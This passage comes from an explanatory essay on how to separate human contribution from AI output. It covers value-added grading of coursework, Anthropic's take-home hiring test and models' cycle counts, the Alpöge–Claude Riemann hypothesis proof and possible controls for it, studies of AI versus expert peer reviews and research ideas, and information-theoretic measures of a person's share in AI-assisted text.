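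*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) offers a much more detailed plan for value-added marking. Students may use AI as much as they like, but they earn marks above a base grade only if their programs improve on what AI had produced before the assignment began. They can see how well the best AI-written programs perform, but they don't have to start from one. Shrivastava planned to try this at Rice University in autumn 2026, and the paper reports no classroom results.

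The assignment concerns Bloom filters, which are compact records of what is in a set. A Bloom filter may wrongly report that an item is present, but it never misses one that is. Designers have to balance memory, speed and the rate of false alarms, so programs can't be ranked by a single measure. The teacher has AI agents write many versions and keeps each one that no other version matches or beats on every measure. The versions kept are called the Pareto frontier. A student gets credit for a program that no version on the frontier matches or beats on every measure.

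With only two measures, a student's surplus can be calculated as an area. Suppose programs get up to 10 points each for speed and compactness. One of the AI's two best programs scores 8 for speed and 4 for compactness, and the other scores 4 and 8. If each program is drawn as a rectangle with a corner at zero and its two scores as sides, the AI's programs together cover 32 + 32 − 16 = 48 square units, where the 16 is their overlap. A student's program that scores 7 and 6 extends beyond that area by (7 − 4) × (6 − 4) = 6 units, which is the student's surplus. A program that scores 7 and 4 adds nothing, because one of the AI's programs is faster and equally compact.

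Small gains could come from measurement error, or from a student paying for more AI attempts than others can afford. The organizers of a September 2026 workshop on computing courses asked how teachers can grade fairly when not every student has paid access to AI (*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, 2026). Shrivastava proposes that the teacher try to beat the frontier using AI alone before releasing the assignment. The largest gain from those attempts, plus a safety margin and an allowance for measurement error, becomes a threshold that students must clear. If the threshold were 4 units in the example, the student with a surplus of 6 would get credit for 2. Every student also gets the same number of trial runs on the course's server, which returns only rough results. These measures limit the advantage of students with more money only if the teacher correctly guesses how much AI a student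 might buy.

The strongest argument for this kind of marking is that the teacher doesn't need to know who used AI. Under Shrivastava's plan, a student who copies the AI gets the base grade whether or not anyone notices. Marking that depends on who used AI is harder. Boston University's *Student-Designed Policy on Use of Generative AI Adopted by Data Sciences Faculty*, adopted in 2023, required teachers to hold students who used language models to a different baseline from those who didn't, and to give no marks for merely reproducing a model's output. Teachers therefore had to work out who had used a model and how much, and the policy told them to use detection software. In a 2026 survey of British undergraduates that Shrivastava cites, 94% used generative AI to help with assessed work.

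A surplus shows that a program is better than the AI's, but not that the student understands it or even wrote it. Shrivastava therefore recommends collecting design reports and records of prompts, and asking students about their work in person. The method also works much better for programs, which a computer can score, than for essays or ethical arguments.

It's also possible that no student will beat the frontier. Shrivastava wouldn't take that as proof that the skill is useless, because the scoring might be too narrow or the students might have had too little support. Students may also need to understand Bloom filters before they can learn anything more advanced. But if that knowledge gives them no measurable advantage over someone who just has AI, Shrivastava would consider moving the main marks in an advanced course to something harder that builds on it. Shrivastava accepts that introductory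 courses may still need short tests without AI.

### Anthropic's take-home test

An employer has less reason than a teacher to reward work that a model could do equally well. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes how models' ability to do such work affected a hiring test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The test was for performance engineers, who make software run faster on specialized chips. Candidates had four hours to rewrite a slow program for a simulated chip so that it finished in as few clock cycles as possible. They could use AI, as they would on the job.

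Hume designed the test in two weeks, and Anthropic has used it since early 2024. More than 1,000 candidates took it, and dozens of them now work there. One person in the first group scored far above everyone else and, once hired, soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little else to recommend them on paper. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic can't know how well the people it rejected would have done.

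By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher if they had given the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. The strongest candidates still stood out, so a pass mark at the model's level could have worked for an employer that wanted only them. Hume instead found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the task from that point. The new version put more weight on clever ideas and less on writing a lot of code. Its time limit was two hours, mainly to make scheduling easier.

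The second version lasted several months. In a two-hour session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people did, that it had hit a limit of the chip. After Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found the trick it had missed and matched the best human result. Hume's hint meant that the session was not a pure model-only baseline, but in a more rigorous automated setup, Opus 4.5 beat the human results within two hours. The best human result wasn't a human-only score either. That candidate had relied heavily on Claude 4, so the new model alone had caught up with an excellent engineer using the old one.

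Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Others proposed the threshold rule, which would require candidates to "substantially outperform what Claude Code achieves alone" (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent). Hume rejected it because of the two-hour time limit. People typically spent half of that time reading and understanding the problem. By then Claude would be far ahead, and a candidate trying to direct it would always be catching up with what it had already done, so the best strategy might have been to watch Claude work.

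Hume next tried a harder problem, based on one of the trickiest optimizations from the job. Opus 4.5 solved it in a way Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule out that solution, and Opus 4.5 solved the new version when it had longer to think. Many engineers had faced similar problems, so the model's training data probably contained a lot about them.

The third version of the test is a set of puzzles, inspired by video games, in which candidates program with a very small, unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried it on, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than Hume could outperform the model. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well, but Hume regrets that the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original test did.

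### People with more time

Anthropic also released the original test to the public with no time limit, and this time it used the threshold rule. It invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best result when Opus 4.5 came out, to send in their code and a résumé. Hume wrote that the fastest human solution ever submitted was substantially better than Claude's best, even when Claude had a great deal of computing time. So this kind of task could no longer separate the best candidates from the model in two hours, but it still could when people had longer.

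Passing the public threshold didn't require years of experience. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo recalls not understanding the task or its vocabulary at first, using AI as a teacher, and eventually reaching 1,474 cycles. An employer might be impressed that someone could learn so much, but shouldn't treat the score as proof of existing expertise.

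Newer models have since passed the threshold too. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, a page for a public leaderboard, lists single runs by several models, including one in which Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles.

| Solver | Conditions | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
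| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours, automated setup | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, automated setup | 1,487 |
| Tejo | AI help, no time limit | 1,474 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One three-hour run | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, improved setup | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | One four-hour run | 999 |

A candidate could now probably get below 1,487 by giving the task to Fable 5 and waiting four hours. Hume didn't publish the best human score, so it's unclear whether people with unlimited time still outperform models.

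### What a learner or an employer needs

Children still learn arithmetic, although calculators are better at it, because they need it to understand later material. Karjus and colleagues similarly value essays for developing thinking and problem-solving, whether or not a machine writes better ones. A student may need to work below the model's level for several years before producing anything above it, and a teacher who fails all of that work may stop the student from getting there. For students at this stage, a supervised test without AI, scored against what the course has taught, is more useful than a comparison with the model.

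The rule makes more sense near the end of students' education, when they are about to compete for jobs that involve AI. It can also protect honest students, because if a copied project passes, employers can no longer learn much from a pass about anyone who took the course. Value-added marking seems better here because it gives weaker students the same starting point as everyone else but gives no credit for submitting the model's draft unchanged.

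For an employer, how far a candidate outscores the model is closer to what matters, since the model is available anyway for a fraction of a salary. But a pass mark based on how candidates score working alone could reject useful people, such as the toxicologist who was less accurate than the model overall but much more accurate on baked goods.

A timed test may also measure the margin on work that differs from the job. According to Hume, Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical knowledge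 and implementation. An engineer who adds nothing in two hours of optimizing a small program could still add a great deal in such a job.

Another Anthropic manager has given up on coding tests for the time being. Rieseberg (2026), in *Hunger beats tenure*, writes that small coding exercises used to be a weak but useful sign of who would do well, but that Claude is now better at them. The people with the most impact on Rieseberg's teams succeed regardless of how well they do on these tests. This is one manager's impression, but it concerns job performance, which comparing test scores with a model's does not measure.

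Most employers haven't followed. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Rieseberg's team, which hasn't settled on a replacement for the interviews, and that Anthropic still tells applicants not to use AI in tests unless it says otherwise. It also cites an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the jobs site ZipRecruiter. In the information sector, 62.5% required formal skills tests, and around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. These tests can measure what a person knows unaided, but not what that person would add to a model's output.

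Seldo (2026) recounts in *A proposal* that the software company Canva replaced an interview round on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI. Seldo would go further and have candidates question a chatbot that plays a customer, then build something with a second model, to test whether they can work out what the customer needs. An employer could also have the second model question the chatbot and build something without a candidate, then compare the result with what the candidates build.

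## Separating the human part of research results

An employer can give the same hiring test to a thousand candidates and run a model on it repeatedly, but a research result usually happens once, and nobody can see what the model would have done without the researcher. A person also chose the problem, perhaps because they suspected it was ready to be solved, and that choice may be a large part of their contribution. Once the result is public, a model that retries the problem may have seen the answer in its training data or on the web.

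### What Alpöge guided

All of these difficulties arise with the most famous result so far from a person working with AI, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four machine checks of the proof, all completed without errors. These checks show that the proof is correct, but their results would be the same whether Alpöge had supplied every idea or none.

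The main evidence about who did what is Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them work on combining two quite different ideas from a toy setting, a much simpler version of the problem. He then guided Claude to the right full-scale setting in which to try them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

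Alpöge gives one example. The proof derives from an older argument by Stepanov about a related problem. That argument depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function hits zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The ideas from the toy setting led the pair to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments.

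By this account, Alpöge supplied the direction and Claude supplied much of what followed. But the account is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that sells the model. It also doesn't show whether Claude would have found the direction by itself.

Several commentators think Claude would not have proved the Riemann Hypothesis without Levent Alpöge's guidance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, says the proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, summarizes the magazine's comparison. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues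 that current AI could not have done it alone, because the solution took extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician.

Marcus may be right that the model needed guidance, but his only evidence is that Alpöge guided it. OpenAI's results don't settle the question either, because they show only that models can solve some open problems from one prompt, and the Riemann hypothesis may not be that kind of problem.

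The names on a paper don't show how much humans contributed, because they depend on company policy. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI now publishes its mathematical results under the company's name with no human authors, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a declaration on the subject that thousands of others have signed, told the magazine that authorship used to combine many things. An author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions. A model-only baseline could at most help measure the human contribution to the first two.

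### The closest thing to a model-only run

In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the hypothesis with almost no human guidance. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

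Claude made progress on a problem related to the hypothesis but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where they would all lie if the hypothesis were true, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

Comparing August as the model-only arm with November as the team arm doesn't isolate Alpöge's contribution, because the model may have changed in between and the mathematics available to it had changed. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so the proof may have relied partly on another company's AI. The August attempt also lasted only two sessions, while Alpöge worked with Claude for much longer. Anthropic didn't expect the August techniques to lead to a proof, so that attempt had probably not come close.

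Nobody appears to have rerun the November model without Alpöge's guidance. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Anthropic had not released the model, so outsiders could not easily rerun it.

A draft proof by Alessandro Masullo also offers a loose human-only comparison. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it hours after Alpöge's announcement, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Masullo wrote it without AI. The draft is 940 pages long, and Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has problems. Because Masullo is a different person pursuing a different proof, his draft is little evidence of what Alpöge would have achieved alone.

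### Taking away one piece of guidance at a time

A proper control would run the exact version of Claude that Alpöge used, because a later model might have trained on the proof. The model would have to run without access to the web, Alpöge's files or any memory of the original conversations. It would still have access to the mathematics published before he began, since Alpöge and Claude had that too.

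The evaluators could also leak information, because they now know the answer. Someone who knows that theta lifts matter could reveal this by encouraging the model just as it mentions them. Having a program send the same few messages in every run would be safer. Even telling the model that a proof exists could help it. Anthropic thinks Sumner's encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress, and Alpöge could not have told Claude that the problem was definitely solvable.

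The evaluators would then supply some pieces of Alpöge's guidance and withhold others. Suppose they ran the model ten times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Guidance the model receives | Runs that reach a proof |
|---|---|
| The two ideas and the situation to try them in | 8 of 10 |
| The two ideas only | 5 of 10 |
| The situation only | 1 of 10 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 |

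Withholding the situation reduces the number of proofs by three, and withholding the ideas reduces it by seven. These reductions add up to ten, although all of the guidance together produced only eight, because each piece is more useful when the model also has the other. Any division of the eight between the two pieces would be partly arbitrary, as with the Shapley values described earlier, so reporting all four results is more informative.

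Ten runs are also too few to settle much. If the situation made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 8 and 5 would turn up about a third of the time. A model with a 25% chance of finding the proof unaided would fail all ten times in about 6% of such experiments. More runs would take a lot of compute. The August attempt used 31 million output tokens, so 40 runs of that size would use more than 1.2 billion, and finding and writing out the full proof probably took far more.

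Replaying Alpöge's messages in a new run might also make no sense, because he was presumably responding to what Claude had just written, and Claude would write something else. If Anthropic kept the conversations, it could instead return to each point where he stepped in, delete his message and everything after it, and let the model continue alone. If Claude still found the proof from a point early in the work, the later guidance was unnecessary. If it succeeded only from points after Alpöge had led it to the right situation, that step was probably his most important contribution.

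### Tasks that researchers choose to hand over

Routine research is easier to measure because there is a lot of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention.

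| Estimated time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These model-only scores from real work are rare and valuable, but they cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and researchers presumably hand over the ones they expect agents to manage. Suppose researchers hand over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents succeed at 46% of those. The success rate across all such tasks could then be anywhere from 23%, if agents would fail at everything the researchers kept, to 73%, if agents would succeed at all of it.

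Selection also makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing serving code. If researchers handed over only serving code in March, agents would complete 25% of what they received. If 40% of the tasks handed over in October were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents would complete about 47%. The success rate would nearly double without the agents getting better at anything. Models did improve between March and October, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Selection could also make the figures understate the improvement, since researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks.

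One solution would be for researchers to list their tasks for the week before deciding which to hand over to agents. The company would then pick some of the listed tasks at random and give them to agents as well, including tasks the researchers planned to do themselves. Comparing the agents' success on tasks researchers would have kept with their success on tasks researchers would have handed over would show how much selection matters.

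Even a random sample would leave out the researchers' work in choosing and specifying the tasks. A 46% success rate for agents also doesn't show how much people contribute to the other 54% of tasks, since they might finish nearly all of them or find that many are impossible. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, so an agent that completes a three-hour task isn't necessarily cheaper than a person. Success rates on delegated tasks can't establish OpenAI's claim, quoted in the same article, that humans are "still central to AI development", though it may well be true.

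### Expert reviews of draft papers

A Harvard study avoids this kind of selection by having a model and paid experts do the same task on the same papers. Gary King and Steven Worthington released the study in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) describes it. King and Worthington used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service that gives researchers feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. Ten of the manuscripts had two human reviews, so there were 134 human reviews in total.

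Specialists in each field chose the reviewers, who knew that good work could lead to another paid assignment. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript on its highest reasoning setting. It had web access and a prompt written for the task, and it ran an average of 12.4 searches per review. This setup was a much stronger baseline than pasting a paper into a chatbot and asking for comments.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each human review with Claude's review of the same paper. It preferred Claude's in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed when the researchers reversed the order of the reviews, so they counted both as undecided. One figure in the researchers' paper appears to show Claude winning all 134, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

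The 132 to 0 result may reflect the judge's preferences as well as the quality of the reviews. AI judges tend to favor model-written text, as discussed earlier, and this could decide every pair if the reviews were otherwise close. As a check, three former journal editors each compared ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which review was which, and they still chose Claude's in 26 of 30 cases. But the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a review seemed thorough and useful but not whether its criticisms were correct.

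King and Worthington examined accuracy separately, using AI reviews written without web access or other tools. They checked each reviewer's assessments of claims in the manuscripts and counted an assessment as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claude was wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), and the human reviewers were wrong in 152 of 956 (15.9%). This is probably the strongest evidence in the study, because it doesn't depend on which review a judge liked better. However, assessments that nobody could verify counted toward the total but not as errors, so a reviewer could lower their error rate by making vague remarks. The error rate also doesn't show whether a reviewer missed a paper's most serious flaw.

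In a survey, 65 of 74 authors rated the quality of their human review as high or very high. They rated only the human reviews, so their answers can't show whether they would have found human or model reviews more useful. The answers do show that people can be very satisfied with expert work that loses nearly every comparison with a model's.

On these measures, the experts' contribution over the model was negative. Like Microsoft's study of diagnosis, the study had no team arm, so it's unclear how the experts would have done with Claude's review in front of them. Someone who knows how a survey was carried out might add one decisive objection to an otherwise better AI review. The study also didn't track how authors changed their papers or whether journals accepted them, and the results may not apply outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. King and Worthington, who created and operate rapidPeer,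 disclosed this as a conflict of interest, though they say the findings don't favor the service.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The most useful feedback is whatever most improves the finished paper, but a judge who sees only the feedback has to guess which feedback will do that. Two studies of research ideas show how much such guesses can matter.

In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, 49 of whom each wrote a research proposal. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a model then put all the proposals into a similar style. Expert reviewers scored them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the system's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. Reviewers thought the system's ideas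 were slightly less feasible.

Si and colleagues compared a model's top-ranked ideas with typical ideas from experts. Their system generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them to find the best. The experts mostly came up with an idea for the study, and on average placed it around the middle of their own past ideas. This is a reasonable baseline for a funder who can generate thousands of ideas cheaply, but it is less useful for comparing the model's best ideas with those that experts spend years developing.

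The larger problem was that nobody had tried the ideas. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry them out. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from an expert or the model, so that better researchers could not choose better ideas. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a four-page paper, and experts again reviewed the results without knowing whose idea it was.

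Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure the researchers compared: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

Suppose an expert's idea scores 5.0 as a proposal and 4.0 as a finished project, while the model's idea scores 5.5 and 3.5. The expert's contribution over the model is −0.5 if reviewers judge the proposals and +0.5 if they judge the finished projects. A funder choosing between the proposals would pick the model's idea, and would learn that the expert's was better only after paying for the work.

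An idea can seem novel because nobody has thought of it, or because everyone who thought of it saw why it would fail. A reviewer reading a short proposal may not be able to tell which. Choosing the best-looking ideas from thousands could make this worse, since it favors ideas that look better than they are. Experts who have run similar experiments may discard such ideas before writing them down, but they get little credit for doing so when proposals are compared.

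The second study was small and used a 2024 model, so its results may not hold for current models. People also carried out all the projects, and they may have found other people's ideas easier to work with. But the lesson about timing also applies to King and Worthington's reviews. To learn which reviews lead to better papers, rapidPeer could randomly send some authors only the human review and others only Claude's, then have experts judge the revised papers without knowing which review each author received.

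## Measuring the human part of creative work

Suppose a food regulator wants a poster to warn parents about an additive. A copywriter explains an idea in ten words, and a model turns it into a finished poster. Parents remember this poster better than one the model made without the copywriter. The copywriter has added something to what the model produced alone, even though the model wrote almost every word. Another copywriter might write every word unaided and still produce a worse poster than the model's.

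Whether a person's work is better than a model's is therefore a separate question from how much of a joint work came from the person. Comparing the posters shows which is better, but finding the copywriter's share requires tracing what is in the finished poster back to what the copywriter supplied.

### Trained writers against models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared literary writing by people and by models. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. For each passage, the writers got 20 excerpts from the author, notes on the author's style and a description of what should happen. They had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same material. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained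 it further) on each author's books.

The 28 writers and 131 other readers then compared passages without knowing that any were by AI. Three writers and five readers judged each pair, and a majority vote decided each group's preference. No writer judged their own work.

| Model | Pairs | Writers preferred the human passage | Other readers preferred the human passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 150 | 82.7% | 44.0% |
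| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 90 | 37.8% | 31.1% |

The trained writers judged people much better than the prompted models but worse than the fine-tuned one. Other readers had no clear preference between people and the prompted models. A literary magazine and a mass-market publisher could therefore reach different conclusions about what a trained writer adds. The other readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so their majority votes are a noisy guide to what the public likes.

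The fine-tuned model is a reasonable baseline for a publisher that could train one, but it depends heavily on human work. Training it to imitate Marilynne Robinson required her books, so the result suggests only that a model can outdo a trained imitator of Robinson. The writers were also working in someone else's voice and from someone else's outline, on passages too short to test plot or structure. All the models are from 2024.

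### Ghostwriters and sounding boards

Advertisers can judge ads by counting clicks instead of asking for opinions. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and nonexperts write advertising copy, then ran the ads on major social media platforms. Some participants worked without AI, some used a model as a ghostwriter to draft the ad, and others wrote their own ad and used the model as a sounding board for feedback.

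Nonexperts wrote better ads with the sounding board, almost matching experts. The ghostwriter brought no significant benefit, and experts who used it did worse than experts without AI. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. In *Harnessing Abundance*, a review of research on creative work with AI, Kalman and Wan (2026) add that people with the ghostwriter revised their drafts less.

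The experts' uplift from the ghostwriter was negative, but they may still have improved on its drafts. Suppose an expert's own ad would get 100 clicks and the model's draft 80, and the expert edits the draft into an ad that gets 90. The uplift is −10 clicks, and the expert's contribution over the model is +10. None of the three conditions used the model alone, so the experiment can't show whether the experts improved on its drafts.

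Starting from a person's draft can also limit what a model produces. NYU Stern, New York University's business school, describes experiments in which visual ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads made by human experts. The experts' ads did not perform significantly better when AI modified them. The researchers concluded that working within an existing design limited what the AI could do. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, raters who did not know where texts came from likewise preferred those that GPT-4 had written alone or finalized.

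Even when people improve a model's draft, an employer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports on a trial at Wine Access, whose three writers cost $375,000 a year. Having a specially trained model write the company's marketing emails would cut that cost by about 90%, or by 83% if a person edited the drafts. The editing would cost about 7% of $375,000, or roughly $26,000 a year. It pays for itself only if the edits are worth more than that to the company, for example through extra sales or fewer embarrassing mistakes.

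People's satisfaction with the result doesn't show how much they contributed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay rated it less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without one, but were about as satisfied with it. People who used the model only for information or advice rated their essays much the same as people who wrote without one.

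### Why variety matters

Judging works one at a time, or in pairs, can miss the variety that people add. Suppose the regulator wants ten slogans for its campaign and can test them all before choosing one. Each slogan by a copywriter has a 20% chance of working, and each by the model has a 30% chance. But the copywriters' slogans use ten unrelated ideas, while the model's are all versions of one idea, so they work or fail together.

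| Slogans tested | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Ten by copywriters | 89% |
| Ten by the model | 30% |
| Nine by the model, one by a copywriter | 44% |

The model's slogans would beat the copywriters' in most one-to-one comparisons, but the copywriters' set is far more likely to contain one that works. Replacing one slogan in the model's set with a copywriter's raises its chance of success by 14 percentage points, even though the copywriter's slogan is weaker on average.

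Experiments have found that AI can improve individual works while making them more alike. Kalman and Wan cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individual works more creative but less varied as a group. They also describe an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, such as generating ideas and writing persuasively, the quality of work was more than 40% higher among consultants with GPT-4 than among those without it, but their ideas were more similar. In Chen and Chan's experiment, the ghostwritten ads were the most alike.

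Each consultant therefore has a good reason to use AI, even if the firm ends up with fewer distinct ideas. If the firm grades every proposal separately, it won't notice the drop.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) shows how to measure both the quality and the variety of ideas. It randomly assigned 486 people to develop an idea with one of four versions of an AI assistant or with no assistant. Experts from the car industry rated each idea's quality. To measure variety, the researchers used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The further apart the lists are, the more varied the ideas. Variety alone isn't useful, because nonsensical ideas can also be very different from each other. An evaluator could first discard any idea below a minimum quality and then measure the variety of the rest.

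Kalman and Wan argue that much of the sameness comes from how people choose among ideas. AI can produce more ideas than anyone has time to assess, so people accept the first plausible one. They cite experiments by Luan and colleagues in which people who worked with AI over several rounds did not become more creative, because they increasingly asked for lists of ideas instead of developing any. People did improve when they were instructed to criticize and refine ideas together with the AI. But people may also get similar ideas because the model offers everyone the same ones.

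Comparing the variety of a team's work with the variety of the model's own work helps separate these explanations. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, this comparison suggested that people had added variety to what the AI gave them. Evaluators should also try hard to get variety from the model before crediting people with it. If a better prompt made the model's ten slogans cover five unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one worked would rise from 30% to 83%.

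### How much of a text came from the person

None of these comparisons shows what share of a joint text came from the person. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) estimates this share with information theory, which measures how surprising a message is.

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. The information in an event with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads (p = 1/2) carries 1 bit, and a token the model gave a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the text's information is the sum of its tokens' bits.

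Call the finished text y and whatever the person gave the model x. Xie and colleagues calculate:

- **Self-information**, I(y) = −log p(y), which is how surprising the text is to a model that has received no input.
- **Conditional information**, I(y | x) = −log p(y | x), which is how surprising the same text is to a model that has received the person's input.
- **Human contribution** = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y), which is the share of the surprise that the input removes.

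Suppose a poem carries 400 bits without the person's notes and 300 bits with them. The notes account for 100 of the 400 bits, so the human contribution is 100 / 400 = 0.25. If the notes were unrelated to the poem, it would still carry about 400 bits with them, and the contribution would be about zero. If the notes contained the whole poem and told the model to copy it, the poem would carry close to zero bits with them, and the contribution would be close to 1.

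Suppose someone repeats the calculation with a stronger model, for which the poem carries 250 bits without the notes and 220 with them. The contribution is now 30 / 250 = 0.12, less than half of what it was, for the same poem and notes. The stronger model can predict more of the poem by itself, so the notes add less information. But stronger models don't always lower the figure. If this one made better use of the notes and the poem carried only 150 bits with them, the contribution would be 100 / 250 = 0.40.

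### Checking the measure against human judgment

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, research paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. They had models polish the full texts or write new ones from a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The measured human contribution fell at each step as the models received less of the original, as it should. It also fell when a model wrote a longer text from the same title.

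In an earlier version of the paper, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) report some average scores, all from Llama-3. The human contribution was 85% for polished news articles and 31% for news articles written from only a subject. For texts written from a summary, it was 56% for news articles and 85% for paper abstracts. That difference makes sense, because the summaries of abstracts were much longer relative to the full text. They averaged 68 words for abstracts of 134 words, while the news summaries averaged 78 words for articles of 533.

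The 31% is harder to accept as a person's share of an article when that person supplied about four words. Part of that figure probably comes from the choice of baseline. The baseline model has no input, so the words "generate a news article" also make the text less surprising. Elsewhere in this subject, the baseline model already has its instructions. Suppose the 400-bit poem carries 350 bits once the model has been told to write a poem, and 300 once it also has the notes. The notes then contribute 50 / 350, or about 0.14, instead of 0.25.

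Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of examples, each consisting of an input and its output, and chose the example in each pair with more human contribution. The majority agreed with the measure on 95.93% of the pairs, all but about 61. But Xie and colleagues had included only pairs whose measured contributions differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements were on pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The test therefore provides little evidence about close cases, which people are likely to argue about. Dividing the number of words a person supplied by the number in the finished text would also rank polishing above a summary and a summary above a title. The test doesn't show how much better the probabilities are than this simple ratio.

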